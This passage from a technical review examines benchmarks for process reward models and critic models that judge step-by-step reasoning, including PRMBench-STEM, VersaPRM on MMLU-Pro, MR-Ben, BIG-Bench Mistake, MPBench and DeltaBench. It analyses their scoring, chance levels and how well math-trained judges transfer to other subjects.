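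*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that a new way of labelling steps also raised the overall PRMBench score by about 22% compared with Monte Carlo labels, with the largest gains on soundness.

### Does PRMScore predict best-of-8 results?

A judge that recognizes bad steps should also be good at choosing among solutions. To test this, Song and colleagues had QwQ write eight solutions to each problem from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Each PRM chose the solution whose step scores had the highest product.

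Song and colleagues then compared the results with PRMScore using Somers' D. This statistic is roughly the share of pairs of judges that both measures put in the same order, minus the share put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. For seven PRMs it was −0.05. They see this as a sign that judges can reward solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

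The figure is weak evidence for this, though it may well happen. Somers' D is +0.28 across the thirteen PRMs in the full results. Their best-of-8 averages all lie between 82.6% and 84.4%, so the ranking often depends on a few tenths of a point. Restoring the older Skywork scores would also change Somers' D from +0.28 to about −0.14.

A perfect judge would have reached 92.9%, so the PRMs had room to differ more. This best-of-8 test seems to barely distinguish between PRMs, so it probably cannot show whether PRMScore is a useful guide.

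### PRMBench-STEM: physics, chemistry and biology

PRMBench-STEM has 1,619 problems in physics, 1,543 in chemistry and 2,342 in biology. Song and colleagues built it much as they built the main set, though they do not name the source of the original solutions. It includes the eight categories with planted errors but omits the multi-solution category.

They report that PRMs do worse in science than in mathematics, but the average for the thirteen they tested falls only from 57.2 to about 55. Even this drop depends on the newer Skywork scores. With the older ones, the mathematics average would be 52.7, lower than the science average.

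The raw scores are also hard to compare. The science solutions are shorter, at about seven steps, and about 37% of their steps are wrong, compared with 16% in the main set. PRMScore depends partly on the share of wrong steps, so a judge that approves every step would get 46 on the main set and 39 on the science set.

The "expected" column in the table below corrects for this. It shows the score each PRM would get with 37% wrong steps if it approved good steps and caught bad ones at the same rates as in mathematics. A science score below this value suggests that the PRM judges science less well than mathematics. The correction is rough, because the mix of errors may also differ.

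| PRM | Mathematics | Expected | Biology | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 67 | 73.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 63 | 65.8 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 66 | 67.4 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 56 | 67.5 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 60.5 | 64 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 55 | 53.1 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
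| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 52.0 | 57 | 52.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |
| Llemma-oprm-7B | 50.3 | 53 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 47.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 61 | 47.3 | 48.1 | 50.3 |
| MATHMinos-Mistral-7B | 54.2 | 57 | 47.1 | 49.6 | 46.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 49 | 47.0 | 47.3 | not given |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 51 | 45.5 | 45.6 | 46.5 |
| Llemma-MetaMath-7B | 50.5 | 51 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 46.9 |

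Five of the PRMs score above 60 in every subject, and the other eight stay between 41 and 54, which is close to guessing. ReasonEval-7B and both Qwen PRMs, which were designed for mathematics, do better in science than their mathematics results would predict. The smaller Skywork PRM drops by more than ten points, while the larger one holds steady.

These results do not support a general claim that PRMs fail outside mathematics. Biology should be the furthest of the three subjects from mathematics, yet the PRMs average 55.4 there, 55.2 in chemistry and 55.6 in physics. However, the errors GPT-4o planted may be easier to spot in science than in competition problems. The Qwen PRMs also remain poor at finding redundancy, where they score between 42 and 45.

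The open critics did worse than the PRMs, averaging 47 or 48 in each subject. QwQ scored 54.5 in biology, compared with 63.6 on the main set. The comparison includes no proprietary models, so it does not show how the strongest critics of the time would have done.

*MedPRMBench* reports results for newer critics in medicine, using the same score and the same three groups of errors. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4, GPT-5.2 scored 74.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7, while two groups of open critics averaged about 54. Med-PRM-Reward, a PRM for medical reasoning, caught 83.8% of the bad steps but wrongly rejected so many good ones that it scored only 56.1.

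## MMLU-Pro-CoT: ranking answers in fourteen subjects

PRMBench-STEM covers only the natural sciences. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tests judges in law, history and philosophy, using MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in fourteen subjects, most with ten options. Math-trained PRMs gave almost no help in the subjects furthest from mathematics. The paper's own PRM, also called VersaPRM, was trained on all fourteen subjects and helped in every one. The test has no step labels, so it measures only whether a judge helps to pick the right answer.

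### Two datasets with similar names

Zeng and colleagues released one dataset for testing judges and another for training them, and only the training set has step labels.

| | MMLU-Pro-CoT-Eval (Unlabeled) | MMLU-Pro-CoT-Train (Labeled) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Testing judges | Training judges |
| Questions | About 2,060 | 5,750 |
| Solutions | 128 per question | Up to 16 per question, 84,098 in all |
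| Step labels | None | Written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, wrote the solutions in both sets, and no question appears in both.

For the training set, the larger Llama model marked the first bad step in each solution, if there was one. A step counted as bad if it was incorrect, hard to verify, off topic or a dead end. The model marked a bad step in 47,163 solutions and none in the other 36,935. Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and estimate that about three quarters of the solutions have correct labels.

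The labeling model also received the correct answer, with instructions to mark any step that contradicted it as bad. A solution with a wrong final answer should therefore have at least one step marked bad, even if it is only the last one, so the step labels partly indicate whether the final answer was right.

### Weighted majority voting, worked through

The main test uses weighted majority voting, with the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution:

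total for an answer = sum of the lowest step scores of all solutions with that answer

One MMLU-Pro question, reprinted in a follow-up study, *ContextPRM* (2025), asks which vitamin the body needs for beta-oxidation, the process that breaks down fatty acids. The answer is riboflavin, but some of the sampled solutions chose biotin. Suppose there are eight solutions with these invented scores:

| Answer | Lowest step score of each solution | Plain votes | Weighted total |
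|---|---|---|---|
| Biotin | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Riboflavin | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Thiamin | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

A plain majority vote picks biotin, and the weighted vote picks riboflavin. The judge's gain is the accuracy of weighted voting minus the accuracy of plain voting, both measured over all the questions.

### Why a gain of zero is the chance level

If a judge gives every solution the same score, the weighted vote matches the plain vote and the gain is zero. Random scores have nearly the same effect. With an average score of 0.5, the expected totals in the example are 2.0 for biotin, 1.5 for riboflavin and 0.5 for thiamin, the same order as in the plain vote.

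Random scores can still overturn a close vote. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, riboflavin's three votes will outweigh biotin's four about a quarter of the time. They would almost never overturn a lead of 12 votes to 4. Since the leading answer is right more often than the runner-up, these reversals lower accuracy slightly on average, and a judge with no information should end up at zero or slightly below.

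However, a judge can rank solutions well and still show a gain of zero if its scores are all close together. Suppose that it gives 0.95 to every solution that chose riboflavin and 0.85 to all the others. The ranking is perfect, but biotin still wins the weighted vote by 3.40 to 2.85.

Best-of-N would reveal this skill, but its chance level is different. A judge with random scores picks a random solution, so its expected accuracy is that of a single solution. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's single-solution accuracy on these questions is 50.3%, compared with 57.5% for a majority vote over 16 solutions. A judge can therefore be well above chance in best-of-N and still lose to majority voting. Zeng and colleagues report that the math-trained PRMs did not beat majority voting in best-of-N outside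 mathematics, but this alone does not show that their scores were uninformative.

### Gains by subject

The table shows the accuracy of a plain majority vote over 16 solutions and the gain from each PRM, in percentage points. Based on the training details, "Qwen2.5-Math-PRM" appears to be the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K for ProcessBench, not the later, stronger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Zeng and colleagues trained LlamaPRM800K on math, then trained it further on the multi-subject data to make VersaPRM.

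| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Engineering | 51.67% | −0.60 | +1.46 | +0.60 | +3.60 |
| Computer science | 55.80% | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.60 | +2.80 |
| Business | 61.34% | +0.87 | +1.68 | +1.28 | +3.16 |
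| Economics | 62.00% | +0.33 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +2.27 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Health | 63.36% | +0.57 | +0.14 | +1.14 | +2.14 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | −0.13 | +0.67 | +0.27 | +2.93 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| Other | 55.53% | −0.06 | +0.54 | +1.54 | +3.47 |

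Each subject has about 150 questions, so one question is worth about 0.67 points. The Qwen PRM's gain of 4.80 points in mathematics is about seven questions, and its gain of 2.00 in chemistry is three. In law and philosophy it gained half a question, and in history less than a third of one. (Fractions are possible because the accuracies are apparently averages over several draws of 16 solutions from the 128.)

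Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error, and no single gain this small can be distinguished from zero. But the Qwen PRM's gain is positive in all nine subjects from business to "other", which would happen only about once in 500 times if gains and losses were equally likely. The PRM probably provides some useful information in these subjects, but it adds only about seven correct answers across 1,300 questions. More than a third of that gain comes from business, perhaps because some business questions involve calculation.

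LlamaPRM800K also gained in every subject, by an average of 0.86 points in those nine. Like the Qwen PRM, it was trained only on labels from PRM800K, but its base model is general, while the Qwen PRM's specializes in mathematics. Math-Shepherd's PRM, which did well in physics, gained nothing in biology and lost slightly in four other subjects.

### VersaPRM's gain in law

VersaPRM raised accuracy in law from 35.93% to 43.86% with 16 solutions per question. This gain of 7.93 points is the largest in the table. The law set has 145 questions, so the gain is between 11 and 12 questions. That is a large effect for a set of this size, but the margin of error would still be wide.

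The abstract compares this gain of 7.9% with one of 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. According to the detailed results, Math-Shepherd's PRM gained 1.3% and the Qwen PRM gained only 0.35%. Zeng and colleagues kept the wrong figure in the published conference version. It understates their model's advantage over the Qwen PRM.

VersaPRM had an advantage over the other PRMs because its training data came from the same question bank and the same solution-writing model as the test. Its gains loosely followed the amount of training data in each subject. It gained more than six points in law, chemistry and physics, which each had 500 training questions, and gained least in history, which had only 81. However, it gained only 2.27 points in economics, which also had 500. A version trained only on the mathematics questions did worse than one trained on an equally large mixture of subjects, so familiarity with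 the format does not fully explain the gains.

Zeng and colleagues also tried VersaPRM on solutions from stronger models. The results were similar with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On law questions answered by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, VersaPRM still beat majority voting and the Qwen PRM, but only slightly.

Much of the apparent room for larger gains comes from luck. In Lee and colleagues' measurements, at least one of 16 solutions had the right answer for 85.9% of the questions, 28 points more than majority voting achieved. But someone guessing at random among ten options would pick the right one at least once in 16 tries 81% of the time. A good step judge should reject a solution that reaches the right letter through bad reasoning, even though this would lower its accuracy on this test.

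*ContextPRM* reports larger gains on the same evaluation set. Its PRM takes only the question, the previous step and the current step as input, and is trained to judge whether the current step follows from the previous one. It was trained on the same solutions as VersaPRM, with new labels from GPT-4o mini. In the nine subjects from business to "other", it gained an average of 6.5 points over majority voting, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and 0.5 for math-trained PRMs. In mathematics, it was 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. Zeng and colleagues reported a larger average gain for VersaPRM in the nine subjects, about 3.6 points, possibly because the two studies used different numbers of solutions.

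The vitamin question appears there as an example of an error that VersaPRM missed. VersaPRM scored the false step about biotin 0.98 and 0.99 in two solutions, while ContextPRM scored it 0.01 and 0.003. The example was chosen to show ContextPRM at its best, but it shows that VersaPRM can give a plain factual error a near-perfect score even though it improves the vote overall.

### Step labels against final answers

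VersaPRM's competitors in the original study were majority voting and math-trained PRMs. It did not face an ORM trained on the same fourteen subjects, so the results do not show whether the step labels mattered. Lee and colleagues made this comparison in October 2025, with four kinds of reward model:

| Type | What it learns from | How it scores a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | Whether the final answer is right | Gives one number for the whole solution |
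| Discriminative PRM | Step labels | Gives each step a number, and the lowest one counts |
| Generative ORM | Written checks that end in the right verdict on the answer | Writes a check, and its probability of "Yes" at the end is the score |
| Generative PRM | Written checks that agree with the step labels | Judges the steps in writing up to the first error, then gives a "Yes" or "No" as above |

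VersaPRM is of the second type. For the two generative types, the researchers averaged the score over ten written checks of each solution. They trained all four types on Zeng and colleagues' solutions, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, generated the checks used to train the generative models, and the researchers discarded any that disagreed with the labels.

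In mathematics, where Lee and colleagues trained smaller versions on PRM800K, the results agreed with earlier work. The discriminative PRM generally beat the discriminative ORM, and the generative models did better still. But the ORMs also benefited somewhat from step labels, because a training solution counted as right only if the human labelers had approved every step.

Across the fourteen subjects, the PRMs no longer had an advantage. The next table gives best-of-16 accuracy for solutions from five models. The "single solution" column shows the chance level.

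| Solutions written by | Single solution | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.3% | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 52.4% | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
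| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.9% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The two discriminative models always score within a point of each other. The generative ORM always scores highest, by two to five points, and Lee and colleagues found no subject in which it did notably worse than the others. They call the generative PRM "not competitive", which seems too harsh, since it beats both discriminative models on the solutions from Gemma and the larger Llama.

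The same judges were also tested on other exams. The generative ORM was best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative models were clearly better than the discriminative ones. However, the generative ORM took more than 100 times as long per solution as a discriminative model.

### Do PRMs get worse as solutions get longer?

Lee and colleagues' main explanation for the PRMs' results is that a PRM has more chances to make a mistake in a longer solution. Suppose a PRM wrongly flags each correct step with a probability of 2%, independently. A correct solution with 5 steps then has a 90% chance of having no steps flagged, but one with 30 steps has only a 55% chance.

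They also give a mathematical version of this argument. Let u₁ be the true probability that step 1 is correct, u₂ the probability that step 2 is correct if step 1 is, and so on. The probability that a solution with T steps is right is the product of these numbers. A PRM estimates each of them, and Lee and colleagues assume that the user multiplies the estimates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the error Δ in the logarithm of the final score is the sum of the errors at the individual steps. The expected square of this error then has a lower bound:

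E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is a lower bound on the average variance of the error per step. The term 2kρ allows for errors that partly cancel, which can happen only between steps at most k apart and only to a degree limited by ρ. The argument works only if σ² is larger than 2kρ.

If the errors are independent and unbiased and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical total error is 0.4 after 4 steps and 0.8 after 16. The score is typically off by a factor of about 1.5 for the short solution and 2.2 for the long one. For a generative PRM, the bound is higher because the written checks vary at random. For an ORM, the expected squared error stays below a constant, however long the solution is.

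The proof assumes that the variance of an ORM's error has a limit that does not depend on length. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the contrast with ORMs is less impressive than it looks. An ORM also has to read the whole solution, and a long one could easily be harder to assess.

Another difficulty is that the main experiments used the lowest step score instead of the product. Lee and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the scores, including averaging them. Averaging should help if accumulated errors were the main problem, because independent errors tend to cancel. But it did worse than taking the lowest score for all five solution-writing models.

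The experimental evidence is mixed. When judging whether a solution's final answer was right, both PRMs lost more accuracy than the ORMs as solutions got longer. Lee and colleagues also compared each judge's gain over majority voting in a subject with the average number of steps in that subject's solutions. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the ORMs. With only fourteen subjects, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.53 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so only the generative PRM's result is statistically significant.

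Another problem for the generative PRM was that the filter on its training data removed many long solutions, because they rarely got a written check that agreed with all of their step labels. Relaxing the filter brought the lengths of the training solutions closer to those in the test but raised best-of-16 accuracy by only about half a point, so the filtering can explain only a small part of the model's deficit.

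Lee and colleagues also point to solutions that reach the right answer despite a mistake, which make up 15.3% of ProcessBench. PRMs did especially badly at predicting that these answers were right. This is a weakness in a test of answer selection, particularly with reasoning models that often notice and correct their own mistakes. But a PRM that gives such a solution a low score may have correctly found the bad step, which earns credit on ProcessBench. Some of these solutions also never correct the mistake.

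### What this means for VersaPRM

Lee and colleagues' discriminative PRM is essentially VersaPRM with a different base model. An ORM trained on the same solutions, with labels only for the final answers, did just as well. VersaPRM's gains are therefore good evidence that training on many subjects helps a judge choose answers, but weak evidence that step labels help. Both discriminative models also lost much of their accuracy when Lee and colleagues trained them on one subject at a time, which suggests that the variety of subjects matters more than the type of label.

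Better step labels might still give PRMs an advantage. When Lee and colleagues replaced about 60% of the labels with ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the discriminative PRM improved by one point in best-of-16 and moved slightly ahead of the ORM.

The gain in law is also weak evidence that VersaPRM can find the faulty step in a legal argument. A judge could raise the accuracy of the vote by recognizing which answers are plausible, and VersaPRM's training encourages this to some extent because its labels depend on the correct answer. Lee and colleagues did find that their ORMs use the reasoning. When they replaced the intermediate steps of mathematics solutions with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' accuracy fell sharply. But a model can use the steps to predict an answer without being able to identify the wrong one.

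Lee and colleagues trained all the judges in their fourteen-subject comparison on MMLU-Pro, so their study is not evidence for or against the finding that PRMs trained only on mathematics add little in law, history or philosophy.

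## MR-Ben, BIG-Bench Mistake and MPBench: step labels beyond mathematics

MMLU-Pro-CoT tests only whether a judge helps to pick the right answer. BIG-Bench Mistake, MR-Ben, MPBench and DeltaBench have labels on individual steps, in subjects from logic puzzles to medicine. Their results conflict. On MR-Ben, most math-trained PRMs did far worse outside mathematics, while on DeltaBench they did slightly better in science than in mathematics.

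### BIG-Bench Mistake: logic and symbol puzzles

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) released BIG-Bench Mistake in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. The dataset has 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, doing multistep arithmetic, and closing a string of brackets (the "Dyck languages" task).

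At least three people without special expertise checked each solution for its first wrong step, and the majority label was used. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.979 (1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level). For the bracket task, a program assigned most of the labels.

In one item, the model has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. It compares first letters, then correctly puts "phone" before "ponderosa". In step 4 it gives the order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", leaving out "hypochlorite". Step 5 gives all four words in the right order. The label marks step 4 as the mistake, although the final answer is correct.

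The judge's task is the same as on ProcessBench, but the score is plain accuracy. The chance column below gives the better of two blind strategies, which are always answering "no mistake" and picking one of the possible answers at random. GPT-4's scores come from Tyen and colleagues, and the others from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*

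| Task | Chance | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 16% | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 11% | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 21% | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Dyck languages | 8% | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 11.33% on word sorting and 2.00% on logical deduction, the same scores it would have got by answering "no mistake" every time. The 2023 paper's title, which says LLMs "cannot find reasoning errors", is now out of date, since o3 finds most of the mistakes. GPT-4 already scored 90.7% on shuffled objects when it reasoned about each step before judging it, but the same method cut its score on logical deduction to 10.3%.

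Word sorting is still the hardest task for o3. One reason may be that a judge could reasonably regard the missing word in the example above as harmless, because the next step restores it.

Both studies mainly tested general language models, so they do not show how math-trained PRMs would do. But Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to find mistakes, using data from tasks other than the one being tested. It did better than a large prompted model, so some skill at judging steps carries over between kinds of puzzle.

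### MR-Ben: finding, explaining and correcting the error

*MR-Ben*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from VersaPRM's, covers school and university subjects. The team collected 5,975 solutions by GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium. The mathematics, science and medicine questions come from MMLU, the logic questions from LogiQA, and the programming problems from MHPP, a set of short coding tasks. Zeng and colleagues note that the format may not suit the humanities, because essays are hard to divide into steps.

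The judge has three tasks. It must find the first wrong step, explain what is wrong with it, and correct it. One chemistry question says that helium escapes through a pinhole 5.33 times faster than an unknown gas, and asks which of four gases this is. By Graham's law, the ratio of the speeds is the square root of the unknown gas's molar mass divided by helium's. The unknown gas therefore has a molar mass of about 5.33² × 4 = 114, which fits octane, C₈H₁₈. The solution picks carbon dioxide. The label reads:

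- Location: step 4.
- Explanation: the solution has the ratio upside down, as √(4/44).
- Correction: for carbon dioxide, the ratio should be √(44/4), or about 3.32.

An annotation company supplied the labelers, who had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a trial in their subject. Two people labeled each solution, and a quality controller settled disagreements. Other annotators then reviewed every item, and senior controllers checked a tenth of the items.

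The score combines three measures:

MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × ACC(step) + w₃ × ACC(reason)

ACC(step) is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the first wrong step, and ACC(reason) is the share in which it also explains the error correctly. The correction earns no separate credit. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the judge separates sound solutions from flawed ones:

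MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the sound and flawed solutions that the judge classifies correctly, FP counts the flawed solutions it accepts, and FN counts the sound ones it rejects. If a judge accepts 30 of 40 sound solutions and 20 of 60 flawed ones, its MCC is about 0.41. Random verdicts give an MCC of about 0. Random guessing would find the first wrong step about 15% of the time in most subjects, but would almost never produce a correct explanation. If the three scores were weighted equally, the chance level would be about 5 points.

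Zeng and colleagues chose the weights to separate the tested models as much as possible, so the size of the gaps partly reflects that choice. GPT-4-Turbo graded the explanations, including its own, and agreed with the authors on 92 of 100 samples.

These are the scores of four critics from 2024:

| Subject | Cases | Sound solutions | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
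| Mathematics | 918 | 16.2% | 44.3 | 42.6 | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| Physics | 667 | 47.8% | 42.8 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 62.2 |
| Chemistry | 848 | 45.0% | 44.0 | 48.2 | 55.2 | 60.6 |
| Biology | 1,035 | 59.6% | 44.7 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | 828 | 31.0% | 38.8 | 47.9 | 45.9 | 54.3 |
| Logic | 1,441 | 51.1% | 34.1 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
| Coding | 238 | 31.1% | 53.6 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 65.1 |

Logic was the hardest subject for all four judges, but the order of the other subjects varied by judge. Mathematics was the best subject for the two o1 models and the second worst for GPT-4o.

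Weaker critics often failed because they did not notice that anything was wrong. When told that a solution contained an error, Llama-3-70B found the first wrong step 34.6% of the time, up from 14.5%. GPT-4-Turbo barely improved, from 40.9% to 41.6%.

### Math-trained PRMs on MR-Ben

Pisano and Navigli used only the first of MR-Ben's three tasks, because a PRM that outputs only scores cannot explain or correct an error. They scored it with ProcessBench's F1 and left out coding. The table shows five of the PRMs they used as baselines. They trained the last two themselves, one from a general Llama model on PRM800K's labels and the other from a Qwen mathematics model on Math-Shepherd's. "Qwen PRM800K" is the PRM from the ProcessBench study.

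| Subject | Random guess | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen PRM800K | Skywork-PRM-7B | Llama PRM800K | Qwen Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13 | 55.5 | 47.7 | 21.0 | 39.3 | 25.8 |
| Physics | 15 | 36.4 | 28.7 | 23.1 | 30.7 | 8.3 |
| Chemistry | 15 | 39.5 | 33.2 | 27.1 | 27.3 | 9.4 |
| Biology | 16 | 22.8 | 17.7 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 16 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 10.2 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
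| Logic | 16 | 19.0 | 8.8 | 13.1 | 22.4 | 0.6 |

Four of the five did best in mathematics by a wide margin. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 55.5 in mathematics and averaged 28.2 in the other subjects, with its lowest scores in biology, medicine and logic. GPT-4-Turbo's MR-Score was about the same in biology as in mathematics, so the biology items do not seem inherently harder to judge.

Some of the lowest benchmark scores come from a poor threshold. In logic, the PRM with Math-Shepherd labels accepted 99.5% of the sound solutions but located only 0.3% of the errors. Skywork-PRM-7B made the opposite mistake in medicine, accepting only 7.0% of the sound solutions. Both did worse than random guessing, but this doesn't show that their step scores contain no information.

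Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B retained some skill in logic, where it accepted 73.1% of the sound solutions and located 10.9% of the errors. A judge that accepted 73.1% of all solutions at random and picked a random step in the rest would locate about 5% of the errors. The model's rate in logic was still far below the 45.5% it reached in mathematics.

Missing knowledge is one likely reason PRMs struggle outside mathematics. In a medicine example from Pisano and Navigli, one step confuses RNA's composition with its role in protein synthesis, and the Qwen PRM kept giving fairly high scores after it. They found that additional training on planning problems raised the average score outside mathematics for every PRM they tried it on. They also cite *RetraceQA*, a 2026 benchmark of commonsense reasoning, as evidence that leading PRMs struggle outside mathematics.

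### MPBench: questions with pictures

*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on questions that come with an image. Its 9,745 items cover science, commonsense and mathematics, and derive from an existing dataset with step-by-step solutions. GPT-4o inserted the errors. One co-author and two undergraduate volunteers checked 300 items and agreed more than 95% of the time.

One example shows a roped-off area in a museum, with a large bed and a painting on the wall. The question is what the area might be for. Steps 1 to 3 of the solution give reasons to think it is for displaying artwork. Step 4 is the claim that the lights suit business meetings, and step 5 is the conclusion that the area is for displaying artwork. A judge should reject only step 4.

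The benchmark has three formats:

- **Step correctness:** The judge sees a solution and the correct answer. It must find the first error in one test and label every step in the other. Random guessing scores 9.1 on the first and 50 on the second, for an average of 29.6.
- **Answer aggregation:** The judge scores five solutions, and the researchers select an answer by best-of-N and by weighted voting. The chance level is 40.9 for both.
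- **Process search:** The judge chooses between two possible next steps. The score averages F1 (50 by chance) and MCC (0 by chance), so random choices score 25.

| Format | Judge | Science | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | GPT-4o | 63.1 | 66.2 | 46.3 |
| Step correctness | Gemini-2.0-thinking | 67.3 | 64.7 | 38.2 |
| Step correctness | Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.0 | 31.3 | 29.2 |
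| Answer aggregation | GPT-4o | 75.7 | 72.9 | 68.6 |
| Answer aggregation | Gemini-2.0-thinking | 77.8 | 68.6 | 72.7 |
| Answer aggregation | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.3 | 71.2 | 68.5 |
| Process search | GPT-4o | 77.8 | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| Process search | Gemini-2.0-thinking | 53.1 | 59.4 | 42.9 |
| Process search | Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.3 | 32.7 | 24.3 |

Mathematics has the lowest score in six of the nine rows. The gap is largest in step correctness, where Gemini-2.0-thinking scored 29 points lower in mathematics than in science. The process-search scores exaggerate the differences, because F1 and MCC are both determined by how often the judge picks the right step. GPT-4o's scores correspond to picking the right step about 85% of the time in science and 80% in mathematics.

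This is some evidence that a non-mathematical subject is not always harder to judge than mathematics, but it has several weaknesses. Only 322 of the 3,703 step-correctness items are mathematical. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the labeled error locations may be wrong, particularly in complex mathematics problems, which would lower every judge's score on those problems. Knowing the correct answer may also help more with a question like the museum one, where the bad step plainly conflicts with that answer, than with a long calculation. All twelve judges were general models that read images, so the results don't show how math-trained PRMs transfer.

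### DeltaBench: long chains of thought

DeltaBench gives stronger evidence for the same point, because people labeled errors that models had made on their own. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 long solutions by the reasoning models QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. GPT-4 divided each solution into an average of 16 sections, and people with master's or doctoral degrees judged whether each section contained an error.

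The score is the F1 on wrong sections, calculated for each solution and then averaged. In a solution with 2 wrong sections out of 16, flagging every section would score 22. He et al. set each PRM's threshold one standard deviation below the average score it assigns.

| Judge | Type | Mathematics | Programming | Physics, chemistry, biology | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 29.6 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
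| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 24.2 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 35.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | PRM | 12.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 12.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 0.8 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Critic | 37.6 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 28.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 24.2 | 29.3 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 16.7 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 26.9 |

All 23 judges in the study, including six PRMs, scored higher in the natural sciences than in mathematics. The difference may partly reflect solution length or the share of wrong sections, both of which can vary by subject and affect F1. The science set is also small, with 154 solutions.

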